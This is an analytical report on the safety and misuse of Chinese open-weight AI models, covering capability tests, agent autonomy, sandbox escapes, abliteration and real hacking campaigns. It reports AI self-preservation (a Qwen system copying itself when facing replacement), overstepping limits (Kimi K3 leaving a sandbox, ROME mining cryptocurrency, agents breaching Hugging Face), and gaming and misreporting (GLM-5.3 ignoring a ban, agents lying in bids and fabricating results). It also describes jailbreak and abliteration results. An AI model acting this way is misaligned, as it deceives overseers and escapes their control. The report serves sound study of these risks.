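Reflection didn't let the models reason or write an answer, and instead took whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. A model can't refuse in this format, so the test is a cleaner measure of knowledge, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a user. The questions have been public since 2024, so developers may have trained on them, knowingly or not.

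No outside tester appears to have published a chemical counterpart to BioTIER, VCT or ABC-Bench for Chinese models. The evidence therefore doesn't show how often the models would refuse requests specific to chemical weapons, or whether they could help someone fix laboratory work that had gone wrong.

### Trials with people

The closest thing to an uplift trial with a Chinese model is an exercise Reflection ran before releasing Beam. It recruited 20 people with no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used Kimi K3 and ten used Beam, without knowing which model they had. Each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus, with no help except the model. An expert scored the plans on 14 points, weighted by importance, and on how far each plan got through the required stages.

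The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, apparently out of 100. But eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would be about 1.

The exercise can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. It had no group working without AI, so nobody knows how well the participants would have done with a search engine. It was also too small to rule out rare successes. If a model enabled one novice in 20 to write a good plan, a group of ten would contain no such person about 60% of the time. The score of 56 may have come from an unusually able participant, a lucky run or a real strength of Kimi K3, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

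Nobody carried out the plans. Reflection's scoring sheet left out several essential points because including them would have made the sheet itself dangerous, so even a high-scoring plan might fail. The exercise also couldn't measure practical skill, which people usually learn from others and from their own mistakes.

A randomized trial published in 2026 tested whether leading AI models from mid-2025, none of them Chinese, helped novices in a laboratory. Among its 153 participants, it found no significant difference on the main outcome between those who had the models and those who didn't. This is the best available reason not to treat the VCT scores as a measure of danger. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues note that a 2025 study had already found that models beat human experts on virology troubleshooting questions. Models from that period could therefore outscore experts on written questions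 without making a detectable difference to novices' laboratory work.

However, a trial of that size can easily miss a real effect, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. If one novice in 20 would succeed without AI and the models doubled that rate, a trial with about 76 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference at most about one time in five.

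The result also doesn't apply equally to all Chinese models. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the trial's models are a reasonable guide to V4 Pro and to weaker Chinese models. They are a poor guide to GLM-5.2, which CAISI matched with an American model from December 2025, and to the later Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The match is rough even for V4 Pro, because CAISI's overall scale includes mathematics and hacking but no laboratory work.

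A useful next trial would give one group of novices a current Chinese model and another only a search engine, and have both attempt harmless laboratory work that requires the same skills as making a weapon. The trial would need several hundred people to detect a doubling of a low success rate. A third group could use a closed American model with its filters on, to show what an attacker gains by choosing an open-weight model. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

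## How long can the models work alone, and do they break rules when they do?

An agent working alone on a long task may do things its operator did not ask for or had expressly forbidden. METR's time horizon is the main measure of how much an agent can do unaided. The highest that METR has published for a Chinese model is 58 minutes, for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

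To measure how long each task takes a person, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them roughly the same instructions as the agent, and times those who succeed. It then runs the agent on each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length in human time, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The chance falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the length at which it reaches 50%.

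METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Together with the 50% length, this determines the whole curve. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 50% length is 58 minutes and the 80% length is 12 minutes. Making a task about 4.8 times as long therefore divides the model's odds of success by four, so it has a 20% chance on a task of 4 hours and 40 minutes.

The curve averages over large differences in success rate between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

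An agent's one-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take people, rather than how long the agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR times don't know the project beforehand, so it compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. The tasks are also tidier than most real work because a computer must be able to mark them.

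### The Chinese models' horizons

METR's figures for the five Chinese models below come from its original set of tasks. The last two columns compare each one with the American model whose time horizon on that set was closest.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Closest US model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 minutes | 25 seconds | Below GPT-4 (March 2023) | more than 15 months |
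| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 minutes | 56 seconds | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 18 months |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 18 minutes | 4 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 6 months |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 32 minutes | 4 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated (October 2024) | 7 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 minutes | 12 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 9 months |

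DeepSeek V3 cut the gap from a year and a half to six months. The gap seems to have widened a little since, but three models with uncertain scores are too few to establish a trend. A gap of six to nine months is close to the six to eight months that CAISI estimated for the general ability of Chinese models in 2026.

The gap looks larger in minutes than in months. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month as Kimi K2 Thinking, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on the original tasks, five times as long as Kimi's. When horizons double every few months, a model nine months behind has only a small fraction of the leader's horizon.

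These numbers depend on the tasks as well as the model. In March 2025, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) put the original R1 at slightly over 35 minutes and V3 at slightly under 33, using an earlier set of tasks. The same V3 later scored 18 minutes on the set used in the table. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes and lowered the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 30 minutes to 20. None of the Chinese models has a score on the new set, so comparing Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes with the 12 hours METR now gives Claude Opus 4.6 would be misleading.

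### Hosting and tool problems

METR tests open-weight models through hosting companies, whereas CAISI runs them on servers it controls. METR therefore needs a host that runs the model correctly and, because most of METR's tasks are private, keeps no data. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking through Novita AI. A fault in the host's set-up would lower the score, and it is more likely to appear during a long task.

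METR reports that it dropped about 3% of its R1 runs because the host's service was unstable and the runs timed out. R1 had no built-in way to operate tools, so METR had it write commands as blocks of text that other software carried out. Sometimes R1 wrote no command or several at once, and sometimes it invented the result of a command that had never run. It also recovered poorly from its own mistakes, and often failed to repair its code after several attempts.

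METR noticeably improved R1's performance on practice tasks in less than a week of adjusting the agent software. It concluded that more of this work, or further training of the model as an agent, might make R1 much more capable. The 35-minute figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to a measure of what a determined user could get from R1.

Even so, R1 did slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview, which was four months older, and R1 cost 5 to 28 times less to run, depending on the host. It did worse on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. With 16 hours per problem, it performed about as well as a 28th-percentile human expert. METR judged this probably too weak to speed up AI research much. It also found no strong evidence that R1 could carry out cyberattacks or replicate and adapt on its own.

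### The models METR hasn't timed

By August 2026, METR had published no time horizon for a Chinese model newer than Kimi K2 Thinking. That leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the models that worry testers most. The missing models also include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so METR hasn't singled out Chinese developers. METR says that it has limited staff, that one evaluation takes at least a week or two, and that its published time horizons shouldn't be read as a complete record of the most capable models.

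Other tests allow a rough guess at the models' time horizons. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, whose horizon on the new tasks is 6 hours and 34 minutes. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 got about as far on its simulated company network as Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 5 hours and 20 minutes. Both comparisons put GLM-5.2 at around five or six hours. The comparisons are less consistent for V4 Pro. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, whose horizon is about three and a half hours, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon was about two hours on the original tasks.

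Kimi K3 completed the attack on that network once, and UK AISI estimates the attack would take an expert 20 hours. One success doesn't show that the model has a 20-hour time horizon, which would require succeeding about half the time on many different tasks of that length.

### Can a model copy itself?

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems had crossed what they called a red line by replicating themselves. They gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B software tools for operating a computer and told them to copy themselves. An attempt succeeded if it produced a separate, working copy of the system. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten attempts and Llama in five. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two, since equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven.

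METR measured a time horizon of five minutes for Qwen2.5-72B, so copying itself in Fudan's set-up was probably a short task for a person too. An administrator who already has a model's files and a suitable computer can start a second copy with a few commands. Doing this when told to shows that a model has some skill with computers, but not that it wants to spread or could do so against resistance.

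Replication outside a laboratory would be much harder. The system would have to find a machine powerful enough to run it, pay for the machine or break into it, and keep the copy running after somebody noticed it. The models most capable of managing a copy are also the largest, which makes them the hardest to copy unnoticed. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, which take up about 72 gigabytes at one byte each. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so its files would be nearly 40 times as large, and far fewer computers could run it.

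Anyone can already download an open-weight model's weights, so a model secretly copying them out would add little risk by itself. The added danger is that a copy could keep running with no person in charge of it.

A second Fudan paper, in March 2025, addressed one of the objections, that the models had only followed instructions. According to *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a September 2026 Reuters article in The Straits Times, a system running on Qwen2.5-72B copied itself to another computing environment without being told to, after it came across information that it was going to be replaced. In other tests it devised strategies for surviving a shutdown. The experiments also covered American and French models.

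This is better evidence about behaviour than the 2024 result, but the researchers still built the situation and left the replacement notice where the system would find it. Models learn from large amounts of fiction and commentary in which a machine acts to prevent its replacement, so a scene like this one may prompt the behaviour. A similar notice in a real company's email could do the same. METR's R1 test, which included tasks related to replication, suggests the opposite about capability, though METR tested a different model.

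### GLM-5.3 and the forbidden code

Besides running GLM-5.3 through simulated attacks, Irregular tested whether it followed explicit restrictions. Irregular told the model not to output code reproduced from memory. Pogorelec reports that the model repeatedly output such code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular classed this as reward hacking.

The rule may have been hard for the model to follow. A language model keeps no list of what it has memorised, so it may not be able to tell whether it is recalling a function or composing one. This defence is less convincing for long passages that match exactly, but a few standard lines could easily match by accident. If the model's written reasoning named the original project and the model then reproduced its code, that would be much stronger evidence of a broken rule than a match alone.

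Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code, but only where it wasn't banned, so those cases don't show whether an American model would have ignored the ban.

Whatever the cause, a tester who checked only the answers would have marked these runs as successes. Irregular warns that a developer who rewards correct answers in training without checking how the model reached them may teach it to ignore instructions. It advises companies to monitor a model's reasoning and actions, and to test how reliably it follows restrictions before giving it more access.

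### False claims and hidden failures

In September, Reuters counted at least 20 studies of misbehaviour by agents running on Chinese models, after searching more than 200 documents. The count is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because Reuters was looking for such cases and most came from experiments designed to provoke them. Non-Chinese developers built some of the agents using Chinese models.

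In March 2026, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University, the University of Nottingham Ningbo China and the security company 360 had agents compete for contracts in a simulated tender. Each agent learned what its product could do and what the customer required, then made a bid. The researchers counted the sessions that contained at least one false claim.

| Model | Sessions with at least one false claim |
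|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88% |
| Moonshot's Kimi-K2 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84% |

The agents knew the facts about their products, so ignorance doesn't explain the false claims. But counting sessions with at least one false claim makes deception look more constant than it may have been. If an agent made ten claims in a session and each had a 19% chance of being false, 88% of sessions would contain at least one false claim.

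The agents then reviewed earlier rounds and bid again, and deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. The percentages in the table can't all be starting rates, because a 20-point rise from 84% or 88% would exceed 100%, so they must describe a later stage or a different measure. The increase is the more worrying result, because the agents had learned from experience that exaggeration helped them win. It also matters outside the laboratory, because Chinese government guidance issued in May lists bidding and tendering among the areas where companies could deploy agents. American models in the same experiment produced similar results.

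A December 2025 study by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested how agents report failure. The researchers gave 11 agents, running on Chinese and American models, tasks with broken tools, missing files and other obstacles. Agents running on models from both countries guessed at answers, used other sources in place of the missing ones, simulated results and fabricated files instead of reporting that they couldn't finish.

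The researchers distinguish this from hallucination, where a model presents something invented as fact, because these agents had information showing that the task had failed. The distinction matters in security work because a company that asks an agent to test a software repair could receive a convincing report of a test that never ran. An attacker using an unreliable agent would have the same problem.

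### Kimi K3 leaves a test environment

In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 left a test environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet but had a gap in its set-up. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* describes the environment as one developed by UK AISI, but Frontier Security ran the test to measure the model's defensive skills.

Once outside the sandbox, Kimi K3 looked up the test's reference answers and used them. It did not hack any other organisation's website or service, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, called the episode "specification gaming", another name for reward hacking, and said the model hadn't used a technical exploit.

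*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes the resulting argument over the model's guardrails, the configuration of the environment and the containment of agents. The criticisms of the testers and of the model both have merit. The sandbox gap was the testers' mistake, and Frontier Security itself warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut. But the test was meant to measure problem-solving and instead measured the model's willingness to look up the answers. If nobody told Kimi K3 to stay offline, it went against the testers' intentions but did not break an instruction, which makes its conduct less serious than GLM-5.3's.

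The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported Frontier Security's view that Kimi K3 had insufficient cyber controls. Singer argued that a publicly available model lacks the internal guardrails that the leading American laboratories build in before testing. The comparison is weak because the American models that had escaped in earlier months were either unreleased or running with their safeguards deliberately lowered. The argument is stronger as a warning about deployment, because few people could obtain those American versions, whereas anyone can download the version of Kimi K3 that Frontier Security tested.

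### Comparison with American agents

American agents have done more damage in 2026. The table sets the main American incidents beside the two Chinese ones that came closest.

| Agent | What happened | First made public by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| An OpenAI agent | Breached an Australian government health portal | Reported by the Australian government |
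| Anthropic's models | Attacked other organisations' websites during tests | Anthropic |
| Kimi K3 | Looked up test answers online | Frontier Security |
| ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba | Connected to an outside computer and mined cryptocurrency | Its developers |

ROME is the hardest of these to classify. Its developers reported that, without any instruction, it opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud computer to an external machine and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped it. Reuters found no evidence that ROME had established itself on the external machine or spread further, and concluded from its whole review that no Chinese agent was known to have escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. But ROME did contact an outside system, so the contrast with the American agents that escaped is not clear-cut.

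The least likely explanation for the gap is that the models have different basic inclinations. In the tender experiment and the study of hidden failures, researchers tested both countries' models in the same conditions and found the same kinds of deception. Business Standard reports that Frontier Security traced escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to misconfigured environments and to one evaluation partner. That partner, Irregular, later reported on GLM-5.3. Faulty environments therefore gave American models and Kimi K3 alike a chance to escape, though only some of the American models then interacted with real outside systems.

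Ability may explain part of what happened next, since breaking into a defended website takes more skill than looking up an answer, and the American models are more skilled. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that the Chinese cases were "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that Chinese developers might need to make further advances before they saw such cases. Officials at China's internet regulator put Kimi K3 three to six months behind its leading American rivals, according to a foreign diplomat who spoke to Reuters anonymously. If ability is the main cause, similar incidents could follow in China within a year.

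The number of agents running also matters, because rare failures are less likely to appear in fewer runs. Suppose American developers had four serious incidents in a year, and Chinese developers ran a quarter as many agents in equally risky conditions. With the same chance of failure per run, the Chinese developers would expect one incident and would have none about 37% of the time. Neither side publishes how many agents it runs or in what conditions, so nobody can do this calculation with real figures.

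Limited disclosure could account for the rest. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Reuters that nobody outside knows whether China has had an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because companies might not report it. Companies in China have no duty to tell the public, and anything they disclose in their technical papers is voluntary.

The table suggests a limit to this explanation, though. Hugging Face and the Australian government both spoke publicly about the attacks on their systems. A foreign company that a Chinese agent broke into could also speak publicly, if it could trace the attack. The lack of any such report is therefore some evidence that agents that escaped from Chinese laboratories have not carried out major attacks on foreign systems. It is much weaker evidence about attacks inside China, where the victim might tell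 only the authorities, and about failures that never left a company's own network.

Testers could separate behaviour from the other causes by giving Kimi K3 and several American models the same environment with the same deliberate gap. They could place offline imitations of other companies' websites behind the gap and explicitly tell half of the agents to stay inside. They could then compare the share of agents that left, the share that went on to attack, and the effect of the instruction across models. They would need to test each American model both in its public version and with its safeguards lowered, because its developer's own incidents mostly involved lowered safeguards.

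## What happens to the safeguards once the weights are public?

Because Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.3, whoever holds a copy decides which safeguards to keep. Z.ai can't restore them the way an American company can after lowering its own model's safeguards for a test. Axios reported that Z.ai wrote on X at the model's launch in August 2026 that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model after release.

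### Why refusals are a weak barrier

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't have to run a filter, so the model's trained refusals are the only safeguard left. Further training can undo these refusals. Abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove its refusal behaviour, usually takes less compute than retraining.

Only one person needs the skill to remove the safeguards. If one pupil removes the homework tutor's safeguard against writing essays and posts the altered copy online, the rest of the class can download it without knowing how he did it. His copy is a derivative model, a modified version of a released model, published by its developer or by others.

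Closed services can also repair their weaknesses. When a new jailbreak starts to circulate, OpenAI or Anthropic can update its filters for every user at once. Z.ai can publish an improved GLM, but that doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded, and an attacker has no reason to replace them.

Some developers of open-weight models describe technical safeguards in their reports. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed what the makers of the most downloaded models of 2025 had written about such safeguards, and found that DeepSeek's report on R1 mentioned none of the techniques it looked for. DeepSeek might have used some without reporting them, but R1's results without its filter give little sign of it.

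### Anthropic's attacks on GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well GLM-5.3's refusals held up against people who wanted help with cyberattacks. Kumari gives the results for each condition.

| Condition | How often GLM-5.3 went along |
|---|---|
| Openly malicious request | It refused |
| Misleading prompt | 64% |
| A second jailbreak technique | 92% |
| Abliterated version of the model | 100% |

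The 100% figure applies only to the altered model. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* warns against reading it as proof that anyone can always get past the safeguards of the version Z.ai released. All of these figures measure how often the model took part in a harmful task, not how often the resulting attack would have worked.

The 64% is arguably the most worrying figure, because a misleading prompt takes no technical skill. It fits the pattern CAISI found in GLM-5.2, which refused people who stated a criminal purpose and helped those who didn't. Many attackers therefore wouldn't need an altered model. Pogorelec notes that the official release of GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios.

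None of these attacks worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Outsiders can't abliterate Claude because they don't have its weights. As in CAISI's refusal tests, only the American models had filters, so the comparison doesn't show which company trained its model better. Anthropic also chose the attacks, and other techniques may work on Claude.

Standard refusal tests did not reveal the problem. The released GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of the requests in public collections of harmful prompts, which Tom's Hardware reports was on a par with Anthropic's models. After abliteration, according to ITmedia, it refused about 3% of the requests in JailbreakBench, 2% in HarmBench and 12% in StrongREJECT. The average is just under 6%, which matches the overall figure in Tom's Hardware. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14% after abliteration.

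Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of processor time on the alteration, which cost about $4,400. That is a small sum for a criminal group, and only the first person to make the alteration has to pay it.

The altered model also kept nearly all of its ability. It did as well as the original on science tests, and its scores on some of the cyber tests fell by only a few per cent. Attackers therefore don't have to give up much skill to get an obedient model. In an example Anthropic published, the altered GLM-5.3 identified an instruction as risky and then carried it out. The edit seems to have removed only the model's tendency to stop, leaving it able to identify harm.

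Several developers published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Their modifications may be cruder than Anthropic's, and no outside tester appears to have measured how much ability these versions lost.

Few people can run the full GLM-5.3 model at home, as Tom's Hardware points out. Its 753 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. This stops casual users from running it, but a state-backed group or a well-organised gang can rent the servers.

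### Thousands of altered models, most of them small

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the most detailed count of altered models. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware.

Chinese models were the starting point for 38% of these uncensored models, and Alibaba's Qwen alone for about 30%. Meta's Llama has about the same share as Qwen. DeepSeek's models are also a common source, though well behind Qwen. The Chinese share of new altered models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the spring of 2025, and has stayed between 43% and 51% since. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide use, not to any preference for Chinese models among the people who alter them.

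An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), identified many more uncensored models on Hugging Face, 11,598 in total. However, it included models that never had safeguards to remove, such as an early Mistral model with more than 19 million downloads. Both counts rely on software to classify the models. Lin and colleagues checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. 10a Labs counted pages on Hugging Face, and several pages can hold the same weights.

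The totals overstate the danger from advanced hacking, because 41% of the altered models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. These models are roughly 100 to 250 times smaller than GLM-5.3 and fit on a laptop. A model of that size can write a phishing email or an erotic story, but nothing suggests that it could build a working attack on Chrome.

Figures on how people use the models support the same conclusion. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were tools for hacking, fraud or malware, or products built to exploit the missing safeguards. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots. The applications had about 11,600 stars in total, which GitHub users give to projects they like. That is an average of seven each, so most probably have few users. Lin and colleagues also looked at three underground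 forums and found 32 listings involving uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking.

Altered models are hard to withdraw once published. Other people have repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, often under separate accounts and on other sites. One producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies, which would remain if Hugging Face deleted the originals. People published about 89 new originals a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after somebody released a tool that automates the alterations.

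Some companies now sell access to altered models, so users don't need powerful hardware. 10a Labs found one service offering an abliterated version of GLM-4.7 Flash, an older and smaller Z.ai model. Similar services could offer an altered GLM-5.3 to people who can't run it themselves, although a hosting company, unlike a private computer, can monitor its customers and receive a court order.

### Versions that remove censorship or add safety

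Some people alter Chinese models for purposes other than crime. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors.

Perplexity may have weakened R1's other refusals when it removed the political ones to make R1 1776. Anthropic's single alteration of GLM-5.3 reduced refusals on all three of its benchmarks, which suggests that a model's refusals on different subjects are connected. Perplexity aimed its retraining at particular subjects, so the effect on other refusals may have been smaller. No published test appears to have put the same harmful requests to R1 and R1 1776, so there is no good evidence either way.

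For *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, China Unicom's researchers instead strengthened the safeguards of the full R1 and its six smaller versions. They published the modified models with "Safe" added to the names.

China Unicom counts agreement with the Chinese government as part of safety, as its question about Ren'ai Reef showed. A version of R1 that scores higher on such a test could be less willing to help a fraudster, more willing to repeat the government's position, or both. A tester could separate these effects by giving the original R1, R1 1776 and the "Safe" version CAISI's censorship questions and malicious requests in Chinese and English.

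A safer derivative is useful to a bank or a school that wants to run R1 without writing its own safeguards, but an attacker can still download the original.

### DeepSeek in real attacks

In late October 2026, CrowdStrike reported that a hacking group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China had used DeepSeek's model. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. Its targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telephone companies.

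The group used ARTEX, an open-source program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. It ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A human operator chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

Estimates of the campaign's success depend on the standard of proof. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the hackers were active inside nine organisations, less than 5% of the targets. But the company told the news site CyberScoop that the hackers had compromised about 140, or 70%, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The higher figure includes break-ins that CrowdStrike inferred with only moderate confidence, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

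The clearest sign that the agents helped is their speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may have failed, so the hackers weren't necessarily 40 times as productive. In National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, CrowdStrike's more modest conclusion is that the software probably lets one operator attack more targets at once, with a wider range of techniques, than would be feasible by hand.

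The methods were familiar, according to Help Net Security. In one attack, on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents authentication keys from a 2022 copy of the organisation's mail directory. The agents exploited the keys quickly, but their job would have been much harder without the stolen material the group already had.

There is also little before-and-after evidence of uplift. CrowdStrike had not seen Vapor Panda use AI before, and during the campaign the group moved into sectors it hadn't previously targeted, such as pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy. The agents may have made this possible, or the group may have received new orders.

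iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports a different reading from Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group. He called the campaign a warning shot from "skids", hackers who rely on other people's tools, and said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. His reading and CrowdStrike's have different implications for uplift. If the operators were amateurs, the agents gave them abilities they lacked. If they were experienced spies, the agents mainly saved them time.

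The campaign is much weaker evidence about open weights than about AI agents. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Press accounts don't make clear whether the group ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines or paid for DeepSeek's online service, which the company could have monitored. They also don't mention an abliterated version. If the group used the online service, it would have had the same help even if the model's weights had never been public.

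In an earlier campaign described by the security company Deepwatch, suspected Chinese state hackers also combined Chinese and American products to attack government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. They used DeepSeek V4 Pro for planning and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out commands, so keeping a product closed evidently doesn't stop all attackers from using it.

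ARTEX shows that withdrawing public software has limited effect. Its developer took down the original code in October because of the misuse, iTnews reports, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

### A Chinese model for an American breach

The best-documented defensive use of a Chinese model came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios, Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after American models declined to help.

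The refusals are understandable because an investigator's questions about malicious code can look much like an attacker's. Refusing both protects the public from the attacker but leaves the victim without help at a critical moment.

This is good evidence that strict safeguards can hinder defenders, but weak evidence that defenders need public weights. A closed provider could have given Hugging Face a less restricted model after checking who it was. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. But registration takes time, and a company under attack may not have applied beforehand. It is also not known how much longer the investigation would have taken without GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open-weight models, so it has a reason to publicise a case where one proved useful.

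Z.ai's own evidence of defensive benefit is larger in scale but harder to check. At the launch of GLM-5.3, it claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. It has since taken down its public list of these findings. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers. These are real benefits if the findings were sound, but Z.ai could provide them through its own service without releasing weights.

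Anthropic's researchers benefited from the weights being public because no operator had to approve their work. While testing GLM-5.3, they found exploitable flaws in a browser, in wireless and graphics drivers, and in network device software, and began reporting them to the maintainers. But no operator could have stopped a criminal from finding such flaws and keeping them secret.

### Delays, missing weights and weaker models

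Chinese developers have begun to change how they release their strongest models. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, gave selected security partners early access, and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems. These steps helped those who could repair their software in that time. They did little to preserve GLM-5.3's refusals, since altered versions appeared almost immediately after the weights were released.

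The delay also didn't cover GLM-5.3-Flash, another model in the family. When *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed the main model's weights as still to come, Z.ai had already released Flash's weights under a licence that allows almost any use. Flash later combined two known flaws into a working attack in Anthropic's tests.

Alibaba went further and did not release the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. Nobody outside the company can abliterate that model, and Alibaba can update its filters or close a customer's account. The decision also benefits Alibaba commercially, because customers who can't download the model have to pay the company to use it, so it isn't clear how much safety influenced the choice. The older Qwen models remain public, along with thousands of altered versions.

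Tencent and Moonshot instead reduced the hacking ability of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. This addresses the problem of abliteration, because removing a model's refusals can't give it knowledge it never had. An attacker would have to retrain the model, which takes data, skill and computing power. The weights may contain little of the skill if the developer left attack material out of training from the start, but much of it may remain if the developer only suppressed it in a finished model.

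Ding and Anderson report that Tencent released Hy4 in November 2026, the month after China's Ministry of Commerce proposed its export ban. A month is very little time to train a large model from scratch, so Tencent probably either began before the proposal or weakened the model late in its development.

A company that wants its model to be good at programming may also find it hard to keep the model's hacking skill low. GLM-5.3's skill at exploiting flaws, for instance, grew more than Z.ai had planned. Developers who keep improving their models' coding may have to remove the hacking skill again in each generation. Removing it also takes something away from defenders, although Ding and Anderson write that the recent Chinese models have become better at defensive work.

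### The draft export ban

The Ministry of Commerce's draft covers AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. It could also restrict overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models.

A ban like this would be hard to reconcile with open release. People in every country can download weights posted on a public website, so under a strict reading, Chinese companies could not publish the weights of any listed model. Under a narrower reading, the ban might restrict only sales and online services abroad.

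The ban wouldn't recall GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which are already public. It also wouldn't bind a group operating inside China. If CrowdStrike is right about Vapor Panda's links, the group could keep using the strongest Chinese models after foreign defenders had lost access to them.

Safety may not be the ministry's only aim. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, which tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. Other officials have described the risks in more general terms. China's top economic planning body said in early November that it was speeding up work on new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers.

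### The case for and against open release

Critics of open release worry most that providers can no longer see what users do. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes hackers who manage teams of agents through each stage of a break-in while running the model privately. He notes that Anthropic has reported similar methods. Anthropic could do so because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own servers, no provider would have seen them, and the victims would have had to work out that an AI agent was involved.

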